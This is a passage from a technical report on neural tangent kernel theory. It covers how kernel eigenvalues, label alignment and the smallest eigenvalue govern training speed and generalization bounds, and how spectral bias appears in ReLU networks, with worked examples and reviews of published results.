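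The first eigenvector is almost constant across the digits, so fitting it amounts to raising or lowering all the outputs together. Its eigenvalue is about 42 times the second. This gap depends partly on the multiplier applied to the bias terms, the constants added in each layer. Jacot and colleagues use a multiplier of 0.1. With a multiplier of 1, they found a gap about ten times as large, which makes training harder.

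For the test, they constructed a target instead of using the digit labels. They scaled the second eigenvector to have a root-mean-square value of one over the 512 digits, then added 0.5 times this vector to the network's initial output. The initial residual therefore lay entirely along that eigenvector. If the kernel is constant, the theory predicts that the outputs should move to the target in a straight line, with no error appearing in any other direction, and that the remaining distance should be 0.5e^(-0.00108t). At their learning rate of 1.0, the error should halve about every 640 steps and reach 1% of its initial value after about 4,300 steps. An error along the first eigenvector would need only about 100 steps to shrink as much.

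They trained networks of widths 100, 1,000 and 10,000, twice each, and split the error at every step into a part along the second eigenvector and a part perpendicular to it. In wider networks, the perpendicular part was smaller and the decay along the eigenvector was closer to the predicted exponential, as one would expect if the kernels of narrower networks changed more.

The narrow networks also converged faster than the wide ones, which surprised Jacot and colleagues. They suggest this happened because the kernel grows during training in narrow networks. In another of their experiments, it grew clearly over 200 steps at width 500 but hardly at all at width 10,000. Multiplying the kernel by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by that constant, so a network learns faster as its kernel grows. They add that this does not necessarily give narrow networks an advantage,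 because wide networks have more stable kernels and can in principle use a larger learning rate.

The experiment is a clean test of the decoupling because only one direction had any initial error. For the same reason, it gives no evidence about the small eigenvalues that govern the end of training on ordinary labels.

### The same inputs with different labels

In 2017, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues observed that large networks can reach zero training error even on random labels, but take longer to do so than on the true ones. Arora and colleagues wanted to explain this difference. The convergence theorem of Du and colleagues can't explain it, because the theorem guarantees that each step reduces the loss by at least a certain factor, and that factor depends on λ_min alone, which is the same for every set of labels.

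The theorem in Arora and colleagues keeps all the eigenvalues. After k steps of gradient descent,

‖y - u(k)‖ ≈ sqrt(Σ_i (1 - ηλ_i)^(2k) (v_iᵀy)²),

where λ_i and v_i belong to the limiting kernel matrix. The power (1 - ηλ_i)^k is the discrete counterpart of exp(-λ_i t) with t = ηk. The labels y stand in place of the residual because the theorem assumes very small initial weights, so the outputs start near zero and r(0) is close to -y.

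The proof compares the network with an exactly linear recursion that starts at zero and uses the limiting kernel. The main task is to show that few hidden units switch between active and inactive on any given training input. In a wide layer, each unit's weights move very little, so a unit can switch only if its pre-activation was close to zero at the start. The number of such units grows like the square root of the width, so their share of the layer shrinks toward zero. The remaining units act linearly on that input throughout training, and the proof treats the exceptions as a small disturbance.

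Arora and colleagues then trained such networks on the first two classes of MNIST and, separately, on the first two classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. Each data set had 10,000 training images scaled to length one, with labels of +1 and -1. The networks had 10,000 hidden units, and the learning rate was 0.001. They compared three sets of labels on the same images: the true labels, random labels, and worst-case labels built from the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. The networks fitted the true labels fastest, the random labels more slowly, and the worst-case labels extremely slowly.

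They also computed the size of each component v_iᵀy. The true labels had large components along the leading eigenvectors, while the random labels had components of roughly equal size along all the eigenvectors. The ordering of the three curves thus agrees with the formula, although the theorem does not cover these networks because it requires a width that grows at least as fast as n⁷. For 10,000 images, n⁷ is 10²⁸, and the required width also includes other factors.

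Changing the labels alters neither K nor the total initial loss, since any labels of ±1 have squared length n. What changes is how the loss divides among the fast and slow directions. For independent random signs, the average of (v_iᵀy)² is Σ_j v_ij², where v_ij is entry j of v_i, and this sum is 1 for every unit eigenvector. The average loss under gradient flow from zero outputs is then

½ Σ_i exp(-2λ_i t),

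with every direction counted equally. On these images the eigenvalues fall off quickly, so most directions are slow, and most of a random labeling's error lies in them.

True labels do better at the start of training if images of the same class resemble each other. With outputs near zero, the initial relative rate of decrease is 2yᵀKy/n. For this kernel the diagonal entries are all ½, which gives

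yᵀKy/n = ½ + (1/n) Σ_{i≠j} y_i y_j K_ij.

The sum adds the kernel entry for each pair of images from the same class and subtracts it for each pair from different classes. Under random signs, these terms cancel on average and leave ½. Under the true labels, the sum is positive whenever the same-class entries total more than the different-class entries.

Two labelings of the same inputs can take very different times to fit. For example, four unit inputs might form two pairs, with the members of each pair 10° apart and the two pairs at right angles to each other. K then has the eigenvalues 0.965 and 0.035, each twice. If each pair is a class, the true labels (1, 1, -1, -1) have no component in the slow directions, and the error falls to 1% at t ≈ 4.8. Random ±1 labels have a 3/4 chance of giving opposite signs to the members of at least one pair, and the error on such a pair doesn't fall to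 1% until t ≈ 132.

*Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) reports that correct labels align with the large-eigenvalue directions of JJᵀ much better than false labels do, and that gradient descent therefore fits the correct labels faster. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) uses the eigenfunctions of the tangent kernel as targets on CIFAR-10 images. Validation accuracy fell steadily as the eigenvalue decreased, for both the linearized models and the original networks.

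Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, measured the alignment in five-layer networks on CIFAR-10. (v_iᵀy)² was roughly proportional to λ_i², and the squared component of the initial residual was roughly proportional to λ_i. Both relations exclude the few largest eigenvalues, and both are averages over batches of 100 images, so they describe 100-by-100 kernel matrices. For 1,000 images, the worst-case bound based on λ_min stayed almost flat while the actual loss fell quickly. A formula using every eigenvalue, with the initial error distributed in proportion to λ_i, closely matched the actual loss.

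When λ_i is small enough, λ_i² is much smaller than λ_i, so the labels can account for only a small part of the residual along the slowest directions. The rest must come from the network's random initial outputs. Initializing the network with outputs near zero, as in the theorem of Arora and colleagues, removes that part of the slow error.

To explain the alignment, Marreddy and Liu consider two nearly identical inputs separated by a small angle θ. The squared label component along the slow direction is (y_1 - y_2)²/2. If labels change smoothly with the input, it is at most of order θ², while the eigenvalue is of order θ. This argument gives an upper bound on the component, which is weaker than the exact exponent of 2 that they say it predicts. For labels of ±1, the component is either 0 or 2 and does not scale with θ, so smoothness means that near-duplicates have the same label. A single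 mislabeled near-duplicate breaks this assumption and puts error in one of the slowest directions.

### One number for the difficulty of the labels

The quantity yᵀK⁻¹y combines the eigenvalues and the label components into a single measure:

yᵀK⁻¹y = Σ_i (v_iᵀy)²/λ_i.

A label component counts for more the smaller its eigenvalue is. If the outputs start at zero, this is also the squared length of the total parameter change in the linearized model, which the previous section gave as r(0)ᵀK⁻¹r(0). It has a meaning in terms of training time too. The integral of exp(-2λ_i t) over all t from zero is 1/(2λ_i), so

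∫₀^∞ L(t) dt = ¼ yᵀK⁻¹y.

Labels with a large yᵀK⁻¹y therefore have a large area under their loss curve, and fitting them moves the parameters far. For the two inputs at 10°, yᵀK⁻¹y is about 2.1 when both labels are 1 and about 57 when the labels are 1 and −1.

Arora and colleagues use the same number to bound the error on new data. Their theorem covers any loss function that takes values between 0 and 1, is zero for a correct prediction and changes no faster than the prediction does. If the network is wide enough, starts with small enough weights and trains for long enough, then with high probability its expected loss on a new example is at most

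sqrt(2yᵀK⁻¹y/n)

plus a term that shrinks roughly like 1/√n. The same expression bounds the classification error for labels of ±1. Their proof first shows that the trained weights end up within a distance of about sqrt(yᵀK⁻¹y) from where they started. It then considers all networks within that distance and bounds how well they can match random signs on the training inputs. A set of networks that cannot match random signs well cannot include many that fit the training data by accident. The bound does not depend on the width, and anyone can compute it from the training data before training a network.

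For some simple targets, the measure stays bounded as the training set grows. Arora and colleagues show that if the labels are a linear function β·x, sqrt(yᵀK⁻¹y) is at most 3‖β‖. With ‖β‖ = 1, the main term of the bound is at most sqrt(18/n), which is 0.1 for 1,800 examples. They prove similar results for even powers of β·x and for sums of such functions.

If the labels are random signs instead, yᵀK⁻¹y averages Σ_i 1/λ_i. Under this kernel the n eigenvalues add up to n/2, and the sum of their reciprocals is smallest when they are all equal, so the average is at least 2n. Putting 2n into the bound gives 2, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. The bound should be useless here, because nobody can predict random labels on new images. Arora and colleagues also replaced growing fractions of the true labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones, and the measure closely tracked the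 rise in test error.

This agreement supports using yᵀK⁻¹y to compare labelings of one data set. A large value does not necessarily mean poor generalization, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the error. For the bound to be informative, the target's components along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues must be small. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) concludes from the bound that they must be small for good generalization, but this does not follow, because a network could still predict well when the bound is above 1.

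The same paper presents the bound for labels without noise, and even modest noise weakens it badly. Independent noise of variance σ² adds σ² Σ_i 1/λ_i to the average of yᵀK⁻¹y. This increase is at least 2nσ², so the main term of the bound no longer goes to zero as n grows. When the eigenvalues are unequal, the smallest ones dominate the sum, and the increase can be far larger.

Marreddy and Liu apply their alignment rule to the bound. If (v_iᵀy)² = cλ_i² for every i, then yᵀK⁻¹y equals c times the sum of the eigenvalues, and the smallest eigenvalue no longer dominates. They then bound the test loss by a quantity proportional to that sum divided by n, but they leave out the square root in the bound they started from. The eigenvalues of the kernel used here sum to n/2, so the corrected main term is √c. Whether the bound tightens with more data depends on how c changes with n, and they describe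 c only as a certain constant.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* that the theorem is also limited to networks that behave like a fixed kernel. They replace the fixed kernel with one that sums the dot products of the loss gradients along the whole path of training. For a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, trained on all of CIFAR-10, the resulting bound correlated well with the actual gap between test and training loss. Computing this bound requires training the network first, whereas yᵀK⁻¹y can be computed from the inputs, the labels and the kernel alone.

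## What sets the smallest eigenvalue

With a constant kernel, the loss falls at least as fast as exp(-2λ_min t), as the previous section showed. Taking square roots gives the matching guarantee for the residual,

‖r(t)‖ ≤ exp(-λ_min t) ‖r(0)‖

for any targets and any initial outputs. The two sides are equal after t = 0 only if the initial residual lies entirely in eigen-directions whose eigenvalue is λ_min. Some targets always produce such a residual, so no faster guarantee can cover every set of targets.

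For most other residuals, the bound eventually decays at the right rate but is too large. Let c be the length of the component of r(0) in the eigenspace of λ_min. Late in training only this component is left, and the error is about c·exp(-λ_min t), which is c/‖r(0)‖ times the bound. The bound therefore reaches a given small error later than the actual error does, by ln(‖r(0)‖/c)/λ_min. If c is 1% of the initial residual, the delay is 4.6/λ_min, which is as long as the bound takes to fall to 1% of its initial value.

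Convergence proofs rely on λ_min anyway, because it still gives a guarantee when the kernel changes. The squared length of the loss gradient is ‖Jᵀr‖² = rᵀKr, which is at least λ_min‖r‖², so

‖∇L‖² ≥ 2λ_min L.

Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar (2021) give this inequality as their reason for studying λ_min in *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*. If the smallest eigenvalue of K(t) stays above a positive number c during training, the loss falls at least as fast as exp(-2ct), even if the eigenvectors rotate. Training also cannot stall at a positive loss, because a zero gradient would imply a zero loss. With a constant kernel, the bound on the squared error would be exp(-2λ_min t). The finite-width theorem of Du and colleagues has the slower rate exp(-λ_min t) because their proof lets the smallest eigenvalue drop to half its infinite-width value.

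### Close inputs put a ceiling on it

The smallest eigenvalue is the minimum of vᵀKv over all vectors v of length one, so any such vector gives an upper bound. Let e_i be the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and take v = (e_i - e_j)/√2, the pattern of opposite errors on examples i and j. Since vᵀKv = ‖Jᵀv‖²,

λ_min ≤ ½‖∇f(x_i) - ∇f(x_j)‖² = ½(K_ii + K_jj) - K_ij.

This bound holds for every differentiable model and every pair of training examples, and it is an equality in the two-point example of the previous section. Even among a million examples, a single pair of inputs with nearly the same gradient makes λ_min close to zero.

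For a fixed kernel, λ_min can only fall or stay the same as the training set grows, because padding a vector v with a zero for each new example leaves vᵀKv unchanged.

As two inputs approach each other, the upper bound on the smallest eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to the angle θ between them for ReLU, and in proportion to θ² for a smooth activation function. In a wide ReLU layer, if two inputs of unit length are separated by a small angle θ, a share θ/π of the units are active on exactly one of them. Each of these units contributes its full gradient to the difference, which makes the bound about θ/(2π) when only the first layer is trained. With a smooth activation function, every unit's gradient changes in proportion to θ, and squaring these changes gives a bound proportional to θ².

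Depth raises the ceiling on the smallest eigenvalue, relative to the size of the kernel. Marreddy and Liu use a formula in their proof that applies to wide ReLU networks with L hidden layers, all trained. For two unit inputs separated by a small angle θ, in radians, the eigenvalue of the opposite-error pattern is about Lθ/(2π) times a diagonal entry of K. At 1°, this eigenvalue is about 0.3% of a diagonal entry with one hidden layer and 2.8% with ten.

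### When it is positive

Du and colleagues prove that the limiting kernel matrix of their two-layer ReLU network, with only the first layer trained, has λ_min > 0 if no two training inputs are parallel. Up to a common scale, the gradient for input x_i with respect to a hidden unit's weights w is x_i if w·x_i ≥ 0 and zero otherwise, so it jumps as w crosses the plane w·x_i = 0. If no two inputs are parallel, each has its own plane, and near a typical point of that plane none of the other gradients jumps. A linear combination of the gradients that is zero for every w cannot jump, so its coefficient on the gradient for x_i must be zero. The same argument applies to every input, so the gradients are linearly independent and λ_min > 0.

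"Parallel" includes inputs that point the same way but differ in length. This network has no bias terms, so f(2x) = 2f(x) whatever its weights are, and no amount of training can fit labels that break this rule. Opposite inputs, x and -x, also count as parallel, and they are a subtler case. One opposite pair on its own is harmless, since both eigenvalues are ½. Several pairs may not be. Put six inputs at the corners of a regular hexagon on the unit circle. The entries of K are ½ on the diagonal, 1/6 for neighbors, -1/12 for inputs 120° apart and 0 for opposite ones. For errors that alternate in sign around the hexagon, each row of K gives

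½ - 2·(1/6) - 2·(1/12) - 0 = 0.

K is singular, and training does not reduce the wide network's error on the labels 1, -1, 1, -1, 1, -1. The closest inputs are 60° apart, and the bound from close pairs allows λ_min to be as large as 1/3. Well-separated inputs therefore do not guarantee a positive λ_min.

A trained bias in each hidden unit solves this problem because it acts like an extra input coordinate fixed at 1, and (x, 1) and (x′, 1) are never parallel when x and x′ differ. If the biases are initialized randomly, like the weights, the theorem covers any set of distinct inputs.

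Jacot and colleagues proved that the limiting kernel of a network with biases and at least one hidden layer is positive definite on the unit sphere if the activation function is not a polynomial and does not change arbitrarily fast. It follows that λ_min > 0 for any distinct unit inputs. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) applies the result to ReLU networks without biases, but the hexagon is a counterexample for one hidden layer, even when both layers are trained.

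With a polynomial activation, K becomes singular once there are enough training inputs, however wide the network is. Suppose each hidden unit squares its input and the network's inputs are two-dimensional. The first-layer kernel is then proportional to (x·x′)², and the network can produce only combinations of x_1², x_1x_2 and x_2². K therefore has rank at most 3 at any width, so it is singular for four or more training inputs.

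### Parameters and training examples

The kernel matrix K = JJᵀ has rank at most p, the number of trained parameters, so it is singular whenever p < n. K can also be singular when p ≥ n. In the hexagon example, it stays singular even with infinitely many parameters.

For typical high-dimensional data, however, p need not be much larger than n. *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar, 2024) reviews results by Montanari and Zhong and by Bombari and colleagues in which λ_min is well away from zero once p exceeds n by logarithmic factors. Both results require the input dimension d to grow at least as fast as √n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a network with four hidden units has 12,288 first-layer weights, enough to pass the rank test for 10,000 images. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*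 (2026) gives Montanari and Zhong's condition for width m as md·log(md) > n. As printed, this condition allows md < n, where the kernel of Montanari and Zhong's linearized model is singular, so the logarithm must belong on the other side.

At finite width, the empirical kernel must also be close enough to its limit. For two-layer networks, Du and colleagues show that λ_min at initialization is at least three quarters of its limiting value if the width is of order n²/λ_min², up to a logarithmic factor. The smaller the limiting eigenvalue, the wider the network this bound requires, even before training.

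### Bounds for deep networks in high dimension

Bounding the training time requires a quantitative lower bound on λ_min, not just proof that it is positive. Nguyen and colleagues prove such a bound for deep ReLU networks on random data. They assume that the inputs are drawn independently with typical length √d, and that any slowly varying function of an input stays close to its average with high probability. Gaussian data and uniform data on a sphere satisfy these assumptions. For the limiting kernel with centered data, λ_min is then between a constant times d and a constant times Ld, where L is the number of layers. Rescaling the inputs to length one removes the factor d, leaving a lower bound that depends on neither d nor n.

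The proof expands the kernel in powers of the dot products between inputs. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have a dot product of about 1/√d, so its r-th power is about d^(-r/2). Once r is large enough for n such entries to add up to less than one, the diagonal dominates the matrix of r-th powers and keeps its eigenvalues away from zero. Larger training sets need a higher r, which makes the constant in the bound smaller. The relevant squared coefficient of the ReLU is 0.080 for r = 2, 0.0066 for r = 4 and 0.0020 for r = 6. The theorem works for n well below d^0.75 with r = 2, and for n well below d^1.75 with r = 4. The dimension therefore has to grow with n, but it can grow slowly if a smaller constant is acceptable.

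For finite networks, the result requires only one hidden layer with roughly n units, up to logarithmic factors. This layer can be anywhere in the network, and the others can be much narrower. Comparing the finite kernel with its limit entry by entry would instead require about n⁴ units in every layer. The result applies only to the kernel at initialization. A network with narrow layers may start with λ_min well above zero, but its kernel may still change a lot during training, in which case the exponential guarantee does not follow from the theorem alone.

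### Bounds in low dimension

If d is fixed, inputs get closer together as n grows, so λ_min must fall. Karhadkar and colleagues bound λ_min in this case without assuming a distribution for the inputs. Their result applies to unit inputs in at least three dimensions and a ReLU network with one hidden layer and both layers trained. Let δ be the smallest distance from any input to another input or to another input's opposite, and δ′ the smallest distance between two inputs. If the hidden layer is wide enough, then with high probability λ_min is at least of order δ²/d³, up to logarithms, and at most of order δ′. Including opposites in δ excludes cases like the hexagon, where δ is zero.

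For inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere, a count of pairs gives the typical δ. There are about n²/2 pairs, and the chance that a given pair is within distance δ is proportional to δ^(d-1), because the sphere has d - 1 dimensions. The closest pair is therefore at a distance of about n^(-2/(d-1)). This puts λ_min between about n^(-4/(d-1)) and n^(-2/(d-1)), up to logarithms:

| Input dimension d | Range for n = 10,000 | Range for n = 1,000,000 |
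|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 0.017 to 0.13 | 0.0022 to 0.046 |
| 100 | 0.69 to 0.83 | 0.57 to 0.76 |

The table shows only scaling, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The factor omitted from the lower bound can weaken it considerably. For d = 100, n = 10,000 and a 10% chance of failure, that factor is about 0.023. In three dimensions, the guaranteed time to reach 1% error grows at least in proportion to n, and possibly as fast as n², but in 100 dimensions it hardly depends on n. Karhadkar and colleagues show that λ_min stays roughly constant exactly when d grows at least as fast as log n.

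The width required for the lower bound also falls as the input dimension d grows. The bound holds if the network has about n^(1+4/(d-1)) first-layer weights, which for 10,000 inputs is about 14,500 in 100 dimensions but 10¹² in three. This condition is sufficient but has not been shown to be necessary.

*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) closes the gap between δ² and δ′ for fixed dimension. It proves that, for the limiting kernel of deep ReLU networks with biases and inputs in the unit cube, λ_min is within a constant factor of the smallest distance between two inputs when depth and dimension are fixed. Together with the pair count, this makes λ_min about n^(-2/d) for inputs drawn uniformly at random from the cube.

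The result's upper bound on λ_min follows from the close-pair argument again. The lower bound uses the fact that 1/λ_min is the largest value of yᵀK⁻¹y over targets y of length one. The previous section used yᵀK⁻¹y to measure the difficulty of labels. It is also the smallest squared norm of any function that fits y, under the kernel's norm, which penalizes rough functions. The squared norm of any function that fits y is therefore an upper bound on yᵀK⁻¹y. The proof builds such a function by placing a narrow bump at each input, with a radius of half the smallest distance between inputs so that no two bumps overlap. The squared norm of each bump grows like one over its radius, and because the bumps do not overlap, their squared norms add up to at most a constant times that. Hence 1/λ_min is at most a constant divided by the smallest distance. The proof does not track how the constant depends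 on d, so the result is of little use for images with thousands of pixels.

*A Theory on Flow Matching with Neural Networks* (2026) contains measured eigenvalues for networks that learn to transform random noise into data. Its estimates are averages over five samples:

| Data dimension | λ_min, n = 100 | λ_min, n = 500 | κ, n = 100 | κ, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.322 | 0.126 | 994 | 11,500 |
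| 10 | 1.395 | 0.652 | 223 | 2,250 |
| 20 | 6.502 | 3.015 | 53 | 500 |

λ_min rises with dimension and falls with n, as the theory predicts. But it falls by more than half at every dimension, whereas n^(-2/(d-1)) would predict a drop of only 16% for d = 20. The task differs from the one in the theorems, and the theorems leave out constants and logarithms, so this is no contradiction. It does suggest that the scaling laws are a poor guide to actual values at a few hundred examples. The condition number κ, calculated here from the same estimates, grows about tenfold as n grows fivefold, because the largest eigenvalue rises almost in proportion to n while the smallest one falls.

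### Does the guarantee matter in practice?

If λ_min shrinks toward zero as data accumulate, a guarantee based on it predicts slower and slower training. Marreddy and Liu object that real networks fit most of their data quickly. They argue that earlier theories implicitly assume the worst case, in which all the error lies along the slowest direction. They measured the alignment, as described in the previous section, and found little of the error along that direction.

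The reply does not depend on their particular scaling rule. Choose any rate μ and let ρ be the length of the part of r(0) in directions with eigenvalues below μ. Then

‖r(t)‖² ≤ exp(-2μt)‖r(0)‖² + ρ².

If ρ is smaller than the acceptable error, μ replaces λ_min, and the eigenvalues below μ hardly matter. Take 10,000 unit inputs with labels of ±1 and outputs that start at zero. Suppose two of the inputs are 1° apart and have opposite labels, and their gradients are at right angles to those of all the other inputs. The slow pattern then has a squared component of 2 out of a total of 10,000, or 0.02% of the initial loss. With the two-layer kernel, λ_min is at most 0.0029, so the guaranteed time for the error to fall to 1% of its initial length, or 0.01% of the initial loss, is about 1,600 units. If all the other directions have eigenvalues of at least 0.1, the loss is already down to about 0.02%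 of its initial value by t = 60.

At that point, however, the outputs on the two close inputs are still far from their labels. These errors have little effect on the average loss because they involve only two examples. Fitting every training example requires training until the slow direction converges, and λ_min gives about the right time scale for that.

The smallest eigenvalue also determines how long it takes to fit noise, because independent noise puts equal average error in every direction. Hou and colleagues use their bound to show that, with noisy targets, the predictor is practically indistinguishable from its fully trained limit once t exceeds a constant times n^(6/d), in this report's time units. For 10,000 inputs in ten dimensions, n^(6/d) is about 250.

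Theoretical results also still depend on λ_min. Marreddy and Liu's theorem replaces it in the convergence rate with a sum over the whole spectrum, but the required width grows like λ_min^(-(6L+4)) for L hidden layers. With one hidden layer, halving λ_min multiplies the required width by about 1,000. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* also needs a lower limit on λ_min to control its networks, even though it stops training early. Its estimator outputs zero for the rare training sets on which λ_min falls below that limit. In both proofs, a small λ_min can undermine the assumption that the network stays close to its fixed-kernel approximation, even if the labels have little or no component along the slow directions.

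## The shape of the spectrum and the shape of the loss curve

The smallest eigenvalue governs only the end of training. The rest of the loss curve depends on how the eigenvalues decrease from largest to smallest, and on how much of the target lies along each eigen-direction. Inputs spaced evenly around a circle make a simple first example, because their eigen-directions are waves and each eigenvalue is a short sum.

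### Why the eigen-directions are waves

Suppose that n training inputs lie at equal steps around the unit circle, at angles θ_1, ..., θ_n, and that the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs. Then K_ij = g(θ_i - θ_j), with g(-φ) = g(φ). Each row of K is the row above it shifted by one place, so K is a circulant matrix.

Apply K to the pattern cos(kθ_j), a wave that completes k cycles around the circle. Entry i of the result is Σ_j g(θ_i - θ_j) cos(kθ_j). Write φ = θ_i - θ_j and expand cos(kθ_i - kφ) into cos(kθ_i)cos(kφ) + sin(kθ_i)sin(kφ). The sine terms cancel because g is even, which leaves λ_k cos(kθ_i) with

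λ_k = Σ_φ g(φ) cos(kφ),

where φ runs over the n angles from one input to all the inputs. The wave is therefore an eigenvector, and sin(kθ) is another with the same eigenvalue. This holds for any kernel that depends only on the angle, including the infinite-width kernel of a fully connected network of any depth. The choice of network affects only the eigenvalues.

The two-layer ReLU kernel from the earlier sections is g(φ) = cos φ (π - φ)/(2π) for φ between 0 and π. With eight points, its values are 0.5 at 0°, 0.265 at 45°, 0 at 90°, -0.088 at 135° and 0 at 180°. For frequency 1 the sum is 0.5 + 2(0.265)(0.707) + 2(-0.088)(-0.707) = 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 1. For frequency 3 the cosines at 45° and 135° swap values, and the sum is 0.5 - 0.375 - 0.125 = 0.

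| Frequency | Eigen-directions | λ, no biases | Time to 1% error | λ, with biases | Time to 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.854 | 5.4 | 1.427 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4.6 | 0.927 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 9.2 | 0.25 | 18.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | never | 0.073 | 62.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.146 | 31.4 | 0.073 | 62.9 |

Apart from the gap at frequency 3, slow waves have large eigenvalues and fast waves have small ones, so a network with this kernel fits the smooth part of a target first and the detail later. This is called spectral bias. An early paper on the subject, *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), gives an upper bound of order 1/k on how fast the error can change when the target has a single frequency k. With a fixed kernel, the eigenvalues give the speed itself.

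### The missing frequency

The zero at frequency 3 comes from the ReLU. Since max(z, 0) = z/2 + |z|/2, the output of a two-layer network without biases is a linear function of the input plus a function that takes the same value at x and -x. The difference f(x) - f(-x) is therefore linear in x, and on a circle a linear function is a wave of frequency 1. A wave of frequency 3 also changes sign between opposite points, but it is not linear, so no choice of weights can produce it on a training set that contains the opposite of every input. The hexagon in the previous section is the same case, because errors that alternate in sign around six points are a wave of frequency 3.

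Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, prove that every odd frequency from 3 upward has eigenvalue zero, on circles and on spheres of higher dimension. For data spread evenly around a circle, they list 1/π² for frequency 0, 1/4 for frequency 1, 2(k² + 1)/(π²(k² - 1)²) for even k ≥ 2 and 0 for the other odd frequencies. These are Fourier coefficients, so the values for k ≥ 1 must be halved to put them on the same scale as frequency 0. Multiplying by the number of points, here eight, then gives 0.811, 1, 0.450, 0 and 0.061 for frequencies 0 to 4. The exact eigenvalues are 0.854, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.146, so the zero matches and the other values are close except at the highest frequency.

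If the number of points is odd, no input has an exact opposite and K is not singular. On 51 equally spaced points, for example, cos(3θ) and cos(48θ) take identical values because 48 = 51 - 3, so the network can fit cos(3θ) at those points by producing the even frequency 48. The eigenvalue at frequency 3 is about 0.005, compared with 2.9 at frequency 2. Basri and colleagues trained the second layer of a bias-free network on 51 samples of cos(3θ), and it fitted all of them exactly but oscillated wildly between them. When they trained the first layer on 1,001 points, they stopped after 1,800 iterations because the error on odd frequencies had not fallen significantly. If these points were equally spaced, the eigenvalue at frequency 3 would be about 0.00025, about 30,000 times smaller than at frequency 4.

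Biases restore the missing frequencies. Training one bias per hidden unit adds the share of units active on both inputs, (π - φ)/(2π), to the kernel. This function is a triangular wave, with a constant and odd frequencies whose strength falls as 1/k². Basri and colleagues start the biases at zero and rescale the extended inputs to length one, which gives the kernel (cos φ + 1)(π - φ)/(4π). All its eigenvalues are positive, and at high frequencies they fall as 1/k² for both odd and even k, so doubling the frequency of a target should quadruple the training time.

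To test this, they trained networks on single waves of frequency k until the error fell to 5% of its initial value. The number of passes through the data grew as k^1.94 for a two-layer network with biases, k^1.94 for a network with five hidden layers, and k^2.11 for a residual network with ten. Their theory predicts the shape of these curves but not their height, which they fitted with a constant. For inputs on an ordinary sphere, the predicted exponent is 3, and they measured 2.87 and 3.13. In one of their illustrations, a network learning a sum of waves with frequencies 4 and 14 fitted the first after 50 passes and the whole function after about 22,000. That ratio of 440 is much larger than the predicted (14/4)², or about 12. Either the two fits met different standards of accuracy or that network was far from the fixed-kernel regime.

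### Eigenvalues of the matrix and of the operator

Decay rates such as 1/k² belong to an object that does not depend on any particular sample. If inputs come from a distribution μ, the kernel defines an integral operator T, which turns a function f into

(Tf)(x) = ∫ K(x, x′) f(x′) dμ(x′).

The kernel's integral operator has eigenfunctions defined on the whole input space and usually has infinitely many eigenvalues τ_1 ≥ τ_2 ≥ .... Multiplying a vector by K/n replaces the integral with an average over the sample. For a fixed i, λ_i/n therefore approaches τ_i as n grows, so λ_i is approximately nτ_i for large n. But K has only n eigenvalues, and the smallest can be far from this estimate, as happened for frequency 4 on eight points.

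Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel* that τ_i falls as i^(-(d+1)/d) for fully connected ReLU networks of any fixed depth on d-dimensional inputs. Several earlier proofs assumed inputs uniformly distributed on a sphere. Li and colleagues map a general region of input space onto part of a sphere and show that restricting the kernel to that part does not change the decay rate. Their result covers a wide range of domains and input distributions, but it determines the rate only up to constant factors.

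A kink in the kernel accounts for the exponent. Near x = x′, the ReLU tangent kernel falls in proportion to the distance |x - x′|, and this sharp peak contributes waves whose strength decreases as k^(-(d+1)) with frequency k. The number of independent waves up to frequency k grows as k^d, so the i-th eigenvalue belongs to a frequency of about i^(1/d), which gives i^(-(d+1)/d). High dimension thus makes the decay steeper in frequency but gentler in rank. In one dimension the eigenvalue at rank 1,000 is about a million times smaller than the first; in ten dimensions the same law gives a factor of 2,000. (Basri and colleagues summarize their growth in training time as k^d. Given their results of k² on the circle and k³ on the sphere, d there has to be the number of input coordinates.)

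Smoother activation functions give smoother kernels and steeper spectra. Velikanov and Yarotsky (2021), in *Explicit loss asymptotics in the gradient descent training of neural networks*, replace the ReLU with its q-th power and obtain eigenvalues that fall as i^(-ν) with

ν = 1 + (2q - 1)/d,

except when q is ½, 3/2 or another half-integer. In three dimensions, squaring the ReLU raises ν from 4/3 to 2. The eigenvalue at rank 1,000 is then a million times smaller than the first instead of 10,000 times smaller.

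They also compared the operator's power law with the eigenvalues of actual kernel matrices for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 points. The eigenvalues followed the law only beyond a certain rank. That rank rose with the dimension, so in ten dimensions even a large sample may show little of the asymptotic behavior. The law can also be unreliable for the smallest eigenvalue. Extending the ReLU law to rank n gives a smallest eigenvalue of order n·n^(-(d+1)/d) = n^(-1/d), which is correct for evenly spread inputs. For random inputs, the bound from Hou and colleagues in the previous section gives about n^(-2/d), because the closest pair is much closer together than a typical pair of neighbors.

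### How exponentials add up to a power law

Suppose that the eigenvalues follow λ_k = Λk^(-ν) and the squared components of the initial residual follow c_k² = Ck^(-μ), with μ > 1 so that their sum is finite. The loss is

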